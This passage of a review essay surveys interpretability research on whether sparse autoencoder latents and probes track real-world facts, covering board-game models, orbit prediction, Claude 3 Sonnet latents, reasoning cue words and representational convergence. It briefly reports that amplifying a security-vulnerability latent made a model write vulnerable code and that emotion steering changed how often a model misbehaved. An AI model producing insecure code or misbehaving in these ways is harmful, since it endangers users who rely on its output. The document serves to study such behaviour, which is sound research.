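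In all these cases, a trained probe may find different information in the activations than an SAE does. The probe is trained on the right answers, so it can pick out a direction that an SAE, trained without them, would never find.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In chess, the moves 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 lead to the same position as 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5. A latent that tracks whether White has a knight on f3 should therefore have the same value after both, although the texts differ. The gap between text and board is larger in Othello, where two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and each move turns over any line of the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. The transcript lists only the squares where players put discs, not the discs' current colors.

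In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, without showing it a board or any rules. They could read the position from its activations with a nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was enough if the pieces were labeled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. This makes sense because the model predicts both players' moves, and with these labels the rule for a legal move is the same for both. In its history of this work, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the model's behavior, so the board meets the standard of use as well as that of correlation.

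But these directions came from labeled boards. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the board SAEs would find without labels. They trained over 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model of the same design. The chess model had learned from 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8 percent of the time.

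To compare latents with the board, they treated each latent as a yes-or-no test for a property such as "there is a knight on f3". They scored it by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, *P*, is how often the property is present when the latent signals it, and recall, *R*, is how often the latent signals the property when it is present. *Coverage* is the F₁ score of the best single latent for each property, averaged over all properties. Chess had 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello had 128.

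*Board reconstruction* evaluates latents in combination. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. In 1,000 new games, they marked a property as present whenever any latent selected for it fired, then scored the resulting board.

| Method | Coverage, chess | Coverage, Othello | Reconstruction, chess | Reconstruction, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
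| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

These are the best results for each method, so one SAE may have supplied the coverage score and another the reconstruction score.

Coverage can be much lower than reconstruction when several latents split one concept. Suppose three latents fire only when a knight is on f3, but each fires in a different 30 percent of those positions, perhaps depending on the pieces around the knight. Each has an F₁ of 0.46, but together they have a recall of 0.9 and an F₁ of 0.95. The SAE has found most of the information but divided it into pieces that don't match the concept a person would name, like the split "woman" latents discussed earlier. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT*, a 2024 report, counted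 single latents, so its result is closer to a coverage score and doesn't contradict the reconstruction result.

Heap and colleagues' automatic interpretability scores barely separated large trained models from ones with random weights. Here the difference between trained and random models is very large, because the researchers compared the latents with the board rather than with a label someone wrote after reading the texts. These SAEs clearly found something the models had learned about the position.

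Many other latents followed surface properties, such as the presence of a particular move in the transcript. Some tracked things more abstract than the state of a single square, including one that fired when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. SAEs with 8,192 latents captured more of the board than those with 4,096. The two sizes did equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and of how well the model predicts with the SAE in place, so a researcher without access to the board couldn't have known which SAE was better.

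The SAEs learned their directions without labels, but the researchers needed 1,000 games with known boards to learn what each latent signaled. For a latent that might track the sex of people in news reports, someone would similarly have to supply the actual sex of those people.

### Later work on Othello

Several later studies strengthened the basic result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in linking the models' features to the board without supervision, and very similar features across models.

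Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of the game as well as the position. They used linear probes to separate legal moves from illegal ones, and moves onto an occupied square from moves that trapped no discs. They also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activation moved between turns. This measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With SAE latent values in place of raw activations, the best of eight types of SAE reached about 75 percent. Only some of the eight improved on the raw activations, and the scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped a good deal, so this is modest evidence that SAEs make the rules easier to find.

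What an Othello model learns also depends on its training games. Cao and colleagues recount a 2024 finding by Vafa and colleagues about a model trained on championship play. The model predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. The model trained on random games didn't have this problem. Championship players repeat a few good openings, so a model can predict their moves fairly well from familiar sequences. Ordinary prose probably resembles championship games more than random ones in this respect.

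Even with random games, models represent some squares better than others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that linear probes did worse on squares that had no effect on which moves were legal next. They explain this by separating three ways in which training can teach a model to represent a square at a given turn:

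- The square helps predict the very next move.
- Later positions in the transcript can read this turn's activation through attention, so the loss on later moves also shapes it.
- The model uses the same weights at every turn, so a computation that it learned because it was useful at one turn also runs at the others.

The first of these doesn't measurably help with a square that doesn't affect the next move. The researchers estimated the total influence of training on such squares at between 4.4 and 10.1, compared with 12.1 to 19.1 for squares that mattered immediately. Similarly, a person's sex rarely affects the next token in ordinary text, since few tokens come just before a gendered word. Weaker influence from training could also make a fact harder for an SAE to find, because capturing a weakly represented direction does little to reduce reconstruction error.

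### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) extended the comparison to real places and events. They trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations at the names of places, using true latitudes and longitudes as labels, and did the same with dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes predicted locations and dates quite well for names they hadn't been trained on.

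An atlas doesn't depend on what any particular text says, so this is evidence of correlation with the world. But the text alone may contain enough information to recover the map. Writers tend to mention nearby cities together, and Louwerse and Zwaan argued in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009) that such patterns carry geographical information. Louwerse and Benesh later made the same case for Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Since Middle-earth doesn't exist, recovering a map from a text can't by itself show that the text is about a real place.

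A probe can also produce a coordinate that the model never computes. Suppose a model represents which country a city is in but not its latitude. A probe could assign every French city a latitude of 47.6 degrees. It would be wrong by 3.0 degrees for Lille, 1.3 for Paris and 4.3 for Marseille, which are small errors on a world map. If it also assigned a single suitable latitude to each other country's cities, its overall score would be high.

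A probe has a much harder time locating places by their country alone when its training data leaves out whole countries. When Gurnee and Tegmark tested this, their probes did considerably worse, though still better than chance. This suggests that the models represent some geography beyond a list of countries, but less precisely than the main scores imply.

Because of the co-occurrence objection, a successful probe isn't enough to show that the model has a map and uses it. But the objection doesn't show that the information is false or only about words, since Lille and Paris appear together in texts partly because they are near each other. Dates call for further caution, because a quantity that a probe recovers as one number may not correspond to one latent. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues examined split years into decades and last digits.

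### Belief states in ordinary text

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched a full-sized language model for belief states like those Shai and colleagues had found in small transformers, using an SAE to find candidate locations.

If a model keeps track of three possibilities, its probabilities for them can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The point is at a corner when the model puts all its probability on one possibility, and near the middle when it spreads its probability more evenly. Four possibilities need a pyramid, and any shape of this kind is called a *simplex*. Levinson took a public SAE with 16,384 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and grouped latents whose directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. He then used a small neural network to try to fit a simplex to each group's contribution to the activations. Thirteen groups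 looked promising enough to test further, 11 with three corners and two with four.

Unrelated latents can fit a triangle well by chance if they happen to cover different parts of it. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group did. For comparison, he assigned latents at random to groups of the same sizes and kept the three groups that passed the geometric screening.

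Five of the 13 real groups passed this test, either near the corners of the simplex or in its interior, and two of the five passed in both places. None of the three random groups passed in the reported figures, although one caption mentions a random group that did. Levinson treats this contrast as the central result, but three random groups are too few to support it. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passing groups would be real about 29 percent of the time.

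The test also favors the simplex because a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, and a single latent supplies only one. Two latents unrelated to probabilities could therefore easily predict better together than either does alone. Levinson raises a similar possibility for the group with the strongest result, whose 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions.

Steering gave weaker evidence. Levinson pushed the model's activations towards different corners and checked whether the text changed accordingly. The best group, one of the five that had passed the prediction test, scored 0.42, but a random group scored 0.36. The best group's corners seem to correspond to the first, second and third person, though the second person was hard to recognize even in unsteered text.

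The method recovered all five known hidden parts of an artificial process, with an average R² of 0.61, so it can work when there is a known state to find. Gemma has no such known state, and Levinson says that confirming the interpretation would require texts whose hidden states can be checked. Nearly all the proposed labels for the 13 groups also describe properties of language, such as grammatical person, formality and sentence complexity. Even if every group were a true belief state, most would be beliefs about the text.

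### Proteins and genomes

Biological sequences provide another outside check. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, and compared the latents with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record facts such as where a protein binds a metal. In a single layer, up to 2,548 latents matched known biological concepts, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the model's own neurons in a layer matched, covering 15 concepts.

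Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all branches of life, gives similar results. In *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) report SAE latents that line up with the boundaries between coding and noncoding parts of genes, with elements of protein structure, and with viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The model had no labels for any of these.

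These are impressive results for unaided SAEs, but they don't carry over directly to text about biology. A DNA sequence is part of the organism. It helps determine the structure of the organism's proteins, and natural selection has removed many sequences that didn't work. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often has to be matched by a change in the other, so the statistics of the letters reflect physical contact. A sentence about ovaries reaches the model only after someone has observed something, believed it and decided to write it down, and that person may be mistaken, lying or writing fiction. A gene's sequence isn't a report, so it can't be false in these ways, although a laboratory can misread it.

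A genome's sequence is part of the world, so a latent that tracks the sequence also tracks part of the world. It may still not track what the sequence does. For example, a latent may recognize a string of letters common at binding sites without carrying any information about binding. Such a latent would be the biological counterpart of a token-level feature.

The annotations don't always show whether a latent tracks anything beyond the sequence. Curators take some from laboratory experiments but infer many others from similar sequences. If a database marks a binding site because the site contains a familiar string, and a latent fires on the same string, their agreement isn't independent evidence about binding. Using only the experimental annotations would make the test stronger.

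### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The strongest negative result comes from simulated planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of planets around a sun. It predicted new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Kepler could also predict orbits well, by treating them as ellipses. Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and on the distance *r* between them:

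$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know which of these the transformer resembled. They fine-tuned it on small amounts of data for a new task and examined its predictions on the remaining inputs. A model that already organizes orbits by mass, velocity and position should generalize in those terms. They chose this method over probing the activations because many quantities may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the model relies on. They call their method an *inductive bias probe*, but unlike the probes discussed so far, it changes the model's weights.

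They fine-tuned the model to predict the force on planets in our solar system, showing it 1 percent of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best summarized its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a learner that received the true masses and positions.

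They applied the test to Othello as well. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labeled games, and compared its answers for other games. If φ(*x*) is the board after the moves *x*, and *m̂*(*x*) is the fine-tuned model's answer, the two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x_i)=\hat m(x_j)\mid \phi(x_i)=\phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m(x_i)=\hat m(x_j)\mid \phi(x_i)\neq\phi(x_j)\big)$$

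R-IB is high if the model gives the same answer whenever two games reach the same board, and D-IB is high if it doesn't confuse different boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so having learned the game didn't help on this test.

The models were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves right. These errors are the best experimental support in any of these domains for the sceptic's view, because the models seem to have grouped states of the world by what could come next in the transcript. They also fit Rofin and colleagues' finding that models represent a square less well when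 it doesn't affect the next move.

Linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, which seems to conflict with the fine-tuning results. Both results may hold, because probing shows that the information is available, while fine-tuning shows what a model most easily uses when it has few examples.

### Replies to the orbit test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe for force without changing the model's weights. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the model had done much of the conversion from positions to forces.

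They also found a plausible cause. In all the fine-tuning data they copied from the original experiment, the star had the same mass. Fine-tuning on this data left the layers that changed most with less information about speed and distance, but just as much about mass. This explains the failure on our solar system better than it explains the five strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on 10,000 systems whose stars presumably varied more in mass.

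Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. For simulated supernovas, the models predicted badly and a linear probe found almost nothing, but full fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71, evidently because it taught the model the answer.

The reply also has weaknesses. Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by its results on the same 50 test sets, which probably inflated the score. The formula they extracted contains the correct 1/*r*² term but also an extra term that depends on distance and mass. Finally, reading the force with a probe doesn't show that the model uses the force to predict the next position, which is why the original test avoided probes.

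Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept in *From Kepler to Newton* that the model failed, and look for the reason in how its data was encoded. The original experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighboring intervals were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the model had to learn from examples which positions were close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared in its token vectors as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, a model can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

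Liu and colleagues therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. Newton's law still didn't emerge clearly. When a model's context held 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the context held only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

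The reason is visible in the equation for a small time step, where *a* is the acceleration that the force produces:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t(\Delta t)^2$$

Two positions are enough to predict the third, but only for a model that can work out the acceleration. With 100 positions, a model can fit the curve and continue it.

This makes the negative result weaker evidence against the claim that models track the world. The length of an ellipse is a fact about a planet's path, just as the force on the planet is, so a Keplerian model tracks more than a string of numbers. The result still resembles the LessWrong author's complaint about root causes, since the force produces the ellipse and the model represents the effect better than the cause. The models with the longer context also predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.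 The researchers got Newton's law only by withholding information that made prediction easier.

None of these three studies trained an SAE on an orbit model. An SAE might find directions for the force, the ellipse, or parts of both, and the probe results don't determine which. Results from the board games suggest that it would recover much of what the probes can decode, but spread over latents that each cover only some cases.

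## Features of a subject under discussion and features of the thing itself

Most texts have no known state, such as a board position, to compare with a latent. Researchers usually name a latent after the subject of the passages it fires on. But a latent that tracks theft as a subject differs from one that tracks whether a theft has taken place. The table orders four possible latents by how far they generalize.

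| What the latent follows | It should fire on | It should not fire on |
|---|---|---|
| The word "theft" | "identity theft insurance" | "Somebody took her purse" |
| Theft as a subject, in English | "Somebody took her purse" | The same sentence in French |
| Theft as a subject, in any language or medium | A French crime report, or a photograph of a pickpocket | "She paid for the purse" |
| A theft itself | Accounts from which money has vanished, though nobody mentions it | An article on how to prevent theft |

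The latent fires on progressively more kinds of input from the first row to the third. In the last row, it must also not fire when people merely discuss theft. A latent could therefore fire on theft in every language and in pictures without tracking actual thefts.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in words and pictures

The best-known evidence that latents track more than wording comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

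One latent in the largest SAE fires on the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of the latent's activations matched that description. Strong activations matched well, while some weak ones were on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers also gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every example, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent.

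The latent also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Some latents fire strongly on almost any picture, so the researchers excluded those that were active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Among the remaining latents, the bridge latent ranked first for a picture of the bridge, followed by two latents for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

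These tests rule out a token-level feature, but other latents at the same position are closer to the wording. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents were for:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, across languages
5. the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

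So even for one token, whether SAE latents track words or things depends on which latent a researcher picks.

All of these tests concern mentions or pictures of the bridge. A latent could fire equally on "The bridge is open" and "The bridge has collapsed", since both have the same subject. The researchers also found it hard to measure how reliably a latent fires when its subject is present, and they regard the Wikipedia test as only a basic check. Sonnet accepts images, and its training presumably connected them with text. The shared latent therefore shows how one model links the two, but not that a model trained only on text would arrive at the same concept.

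A model can have a concept even when the dictionary has no latent for it. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. They estimate that finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working latents, and their largest had about 12 million.

### Code, where the text is the thing

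Unlike the text of a news report, the text of a computer program determines most of the facts about the thing itself. For example, the code and the rules of the programming language determine whether a function adds two numbers. So in code, a latent can track a feature of the text and a feature of reality at once.

Templeton and colleagues first noticed the "code error" latent firing on a Python function that used the misspelled variable "rihgt". They found that it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on "turn rihgt" in walking directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It did fire on division by zero and on an instruction to repeat a message −1 times, where nothing was misspelled.

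Steering the latent had matching effects. When the researchers raised it to three times its maximum, the model followed correct code with an invented error message. When they set it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that the faulty function would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the function correctly, though this depended on the exact prompt.

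These are good controls, but some of the code that the latent fires on contains wording that indicates a problem, such as a function named "thisFunctionCrashes". The latent also fires when a program exits with an error code, which is often the proper way to report a failure. This supports the earlier criticism that the latent fires on many things that are not errors in code.

A stricter test would separate the misspelling from the bug:

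| Code | Contains a misspelling | Works |
|---|---|---|
| `def add(left, right): return left + right` | No | Yes |
| `def add(left, right): return left + rihgt` | Yes | No |
| `def add(left, rihgt): return left + rihgt` | Yes | Yes |
| `def add(left, rihgt): return left + right` | Yes | No |

The third function works because it misspells the variable consistently. The error in the fourth is the correctly spelled word. A latent for misspelled code would fire on the last three functions, while a latent for errors would fire only on the second and fourth.

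A latent for addition comes closer to passing a test of this kind. It fires on the function name "bar" if the code defines "bar" to add two numbers, but not if "bar" multiplies them, although the two definitions can differ by a single character. It also fires if "bar" calls another function that adds, but not if that function multiplies. When the researchers increased the latent's activation and asked for the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

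The code-error latent is the strongest evidence from Sonnet that a latent can track a fact. Its value changes when the fact changes, even if the wording hardly does, and it affects the model's answer. The result doesn't carry over directly to reports about people, because no rule determines from the text whether a report is true. Even in code, some facts lie outside the text. One example that activates the latent opens a web address, and whether that fails depends on a remote server.

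### Subjects, instances and speakers

Some of Sonnet's latents respond both to discussions of a thing and to instances of it. One fires on abstract discussions of security vulnerabilities, on code that contains them, and on pictures of people getting past security measures. Turning it up made the model write code with a vulnerability. Templeton and colleagues consider this breadth encouraging, because an SAE trained on discussions of a danger might also detect actual cases. But it also means that the latent's activation alone doesn't show whether the input is a vulnerable program or an article on how to write secure ones.

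Another latent fires on discussions of gender gaps in the professions. The model normally completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" with sometimes "she" and sometimes "he". With this latent set to five times its maximum, the model used feminine pronouns and added that nursing had historically been a female-dominated profession. So a latent for a topic of debate can change pronouns without tracking the gender of anybody in the text. This is another reason not to infer too much from the LessWrong commenter's pronoun result, although removing a latent is a much milder intervention than turning it up this far.

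Latents can also follow something the text implies but does not name. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento" included ones for California, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, none of which the sentence mentions. The latents for California and Los Angeles mattered little when the question was about his team's main rival. The researchers admit they somewhat cherry-picked this example, but it shows that a latent's effect can depend on a fact about Bryant and not only on the words in the prompt.

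Emotions raise a similar problem, because a text can describe an emotion that neither its writer nor its reader feels. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. But the directions for the present speaker overlap with directions that the researchers extracted from third-person stories. A high value along a "fear" direction might therefore reflect a frightened speaker or a frightened character.

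Steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. This supports the claim that later models also have broad concepts that affect their output. It is less direct evidence about SAEs, because the directions came from stories chosen to express particular emotions.

Even a latent for the present speaker follows what the text suggests about that person, who may be hiding their feelings. It is even harder to infer the model's own state from a latent's label. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet about itself, the active latents included ones for insincere replies such as "I'm fine", for ghosts and for machines that become self-aware. They caution that the model may use a latent about emotions to say that it has no emotions. Likewise, an active deception latent doesn't show that a model is deceiving anyone.

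### Cue words and supposed reasoning latents

Researchers often look for reasoning latents by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on other text. Written reasoning is full of characteristic words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that tracks only those words can easily be mislabeled as a reasoning latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether latents found this way track more than the words.

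They begin with a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Suppose that every activation during reasoning contains a direction for a cue word, with length 1. It also contains a part that varies from one solution to the next, has a typical length of 1, and spreads over *n* other directions. If each direction has its own latent and the sparsity penalty λ is 0.4, the penalty lowers every value by 0.2. The cue word's latent keeps a value of 0.8. If *n* is 100, the other values are typically only about 0.1, so most of them become zero. Their theorem limits the average share of the varying part's squared length that the latents keep:

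$$\text{share kept} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2}$$

The limit is about 48 percent for 25 directions and 5 percent for 100. An SAE might similarly keep a direction for the word "she" and lose the many different details that indicate someone is a woman. But the model is based on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is one of the points in dispute. Ma and colleagues offer the model only as motivation for their experiments.

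For each combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts, one study took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. It found the words that most activated each latent and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

That range includes weak effects. In the 14 combinations that the researchers report in most detail, 23 to 66 percent of the latents showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest effect for each latent, which makes the shares somewhat higher.

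Ma and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for 248 latents that had passed the test. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but made a latent fire, and paraphrases of real reasoning that barely activated it. The researchers classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning latents. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

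The paraphrases are the more damaging evidence, because they change the wording and keep the reasoning. Inserting words is a weaker test, because even a latent that tracked women should become more active when "she" is added to a text, since the word is good evidence that the text mentions a woman. Gemini also had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and a latent for a real property with unclear boundaries might fail such a search too. The results count strongly against calling any one of these latents "reasoning", but, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, they don't rule out that the model represents reasoning across many latents.

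Some latents seem to respond to an operation rather than to particular words. Hoang and colleagues found copying latents that were active on random words, so cue words are unlikely to explain them. None of the latents they found for such operations were among those they found for facts about cities and countries.

### Changing one token

A latent that tracks a fact should keep its value when only the wording changes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much replacing a single token can change a text's latents. They added "The previous sentence is about" to short texts to test for the subject of each text, and recorded which latents were most active at the end. They then used an algorithm to search for the replacement token that changed these latents most.

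In Gemma 2 9B, one well-chosen token left only about 20 to 30 percent of the original latents among the most active. A different token nearly doubled the overlap with the latents for an unrelated text. The researchers could also switch off about 90 percent of the individual latents they targeted.

The SAE's description of the model's activations changed a great deal, but the activations themselves changed much less in the respects that the researchers checked. They kept the information about the subject. Linear probes could still detect, for example, whether a news headline was about business. Across three models and four sets of texts, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

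The comparison is slightly unfair to the SAE, because each probe detects one broad property, while the overlap covers many narrow ones. Changing a single token can also change the facts, as when "Mrs" replaces "Mr". Li and colleagues therefore also had a language model replace one word with a synonym, which is closer to ordinary rewording. About 30 percent of the most active latents still changed.

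None of the individual latents tracked in the experiment switched on or off when a word was replaced with a synonym. But these were the most and least active latents for each text, which are the hardest to switch. A strongly active "woman" latent would probably stay active after ordinary rewording, but a complete list of active latents is a less reliable description of what a text is about.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

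Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models trained on different kinds of data are coming to represent things in the same way. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more similar. The most obvious explanation for such convergence would be that the data came from the same world. The researchers propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

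One common measure compares nearest neighbors. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs with captions. For one photograph, a researcher finds the ten others closest to it in the vision model, then the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of those captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 0.3, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

The theoretical argument starts from a world of events that pictures and texts both record. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains it, the shared model would be one in which the dot product of two vectors equals the *pointwise mutual information* of the events they stand for:

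$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The pointwise mutual information of two events is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose half of all people are women and 1 percent of people are pregnant, all of them women. The value for "woman" and "pregnant" is then ln(0.01/(0.5 × 0.01)), or about 0.69. A model can learn that value only from data that record events in roughly the proportions in which they happen. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so "banana" and "yellow" may have quite different values in text and in photographs.

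Researchers have since questioned the measurements. Similarity scores can rise by chance when models use long vectors and the test has few examples. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), using 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the trend towards agreement on the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were neighbors. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that better-performing models are more similar only on the nearest-neighbor measure.

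*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the agreement isn't only local. It reports that, after a similar correction, more capable models also agreed on which items are related across the whole set, but much less on exact distances. Both studies therefore support a weaker form of convergence than Huh and colleagues first described.

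That convergence may also have limits. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend levels off with newer language models and that richer captions don't close the gap. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues find in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and don't expect larger models to overcome it. The data could have this effect because few writers record the angle from which they see a car.

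### Whether models share a world or only texts

Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence about the world than agreement between a language model and a vision model, because the language models may share much of their training text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. On one measure of overall similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. The paper concludes that the convergence remaining after training comes from shared architecture and shared statistics of text, not from a common model of reality.

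The untrained models' score shows that high similarity needn't come from learning. It doesn't establish why the trained models resemble one another, since two networks can be similar for different reasons before and after training. The measure is also a kind that Gröger and colleagues found misleading without correction.

The same question arises for SAE latents. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They paired latents whose activations rose and fell together, then measured how similar the two sets were. One measure, based on matching combinations of latents, reached 0.73 in the middle layers, compared with less than 0.04 for random pairs. Another, based on the distances among latents, reached only 0.22. You and colleagues similarly found that models agree more on which things are related than on how far apart they are.

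Son and colleagues also compared latents for particular subjects. The similarity was 0.63 for nature and people, but 0.03 for countries and people, which is lower than for random pairs. They suggest that the models were unlikely to group countries with people during training. That is hard to believe, given how often texts mention the two together. The two figures also come from different pairs of layers. The results for whole layers are more convincing.

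The agreement between the two models' latents would be surprising if latents depended only on accidents of training, so it is evidence that SAEs find something the models share. But both models come from the same family and were presumably trained on similar text, so a latent for a common phrase or stereotype would match across them as easily as a latent for a fact.

Agreement between vision and language models is harder to explain by text alone, because a photograph records light from an object rather than someone's description of it. Still, people choose what to photograph and how to caption it, and many pictures aren't photographs. Cartoonists drew Napoleon as tiny and writers called him short, although he was about average height for his time. A vision model and a language model could therefore both represent him as short and be wrong.

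*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similarity scores can't determine whether a representation is about one thing or about either of two things. If two models both had the imagined latent that fires for women and for male nurses, their agreement wouldn't show what the latent was about. The paper recommends studying how a model uses a representation in particular tasks.

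Pictures would add little in the case of anisogamy, because ordinary photographs almost never show egg or sperm cells. A vision model might group pictures of women together, and a language model might do the same with descriptions of women, but this agreement would give no reason to think that either model had connected being female with having larger sex cells.
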